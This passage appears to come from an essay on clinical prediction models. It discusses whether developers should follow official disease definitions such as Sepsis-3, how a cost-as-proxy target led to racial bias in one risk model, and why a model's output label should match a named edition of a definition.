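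For Sepsis-3, Seymour and colleagues tested the criteria separately from the definition in words. When a panel keeps the two separate, a developer can see from the published documents which one a revision changed.

### Whether to defer to the official body

One reason to defer to an official panel concerns who should have the authority to define a disease. A panel publishes its reasons, and others can criticize them. A software company that sets its own boundary for a disease makes the same value judgement in code that no patient will read. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such choices openly as values, because expressing them in mathematics makes them less accessible to those they affect.

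When developers choose a prediction target for convenience, the model can underestimate some patients' needs. American health systems use risk models to choose patients with complex illnesses for programs that provide extra help. Many of these models predicted the future cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model in 2019 and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of White patients with similar needs. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost.

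No revision of a disease definition would have changed that target, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose one. The same bias can enter a disease label, for example when patients with poor access to care have fewer blood tests and the labelling code treats a missing test as normal.

Official definitions are also sometimes wrong, as kidney specialists accepted when they removed the race term, and they sometimes conflict. Dutta and colleagues explain that the Sepsis-3 infection rule catches more true infections than the Adult Sepsis Event rule but also includes more patients without an infection, so it suits research on early illness better than national statistics. When official bodies disagree for good reasons, deferring to them doesn't settle what a model should predict.

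It is best to separate what a model learns from what its output is called. A developer may train on measurements, an outcome or an older label if that works better for patients. But anything a hospital displays as "sepsis risk" should match a named edition of an official definition, and the developer should test it against that edition. If the model predicts something else, the hospital should display what it predicts, such as "risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours". Doctors who disagree with the official definition can then still use the prediction, and its meaning won't change unnoticed when a panel revises the definition.
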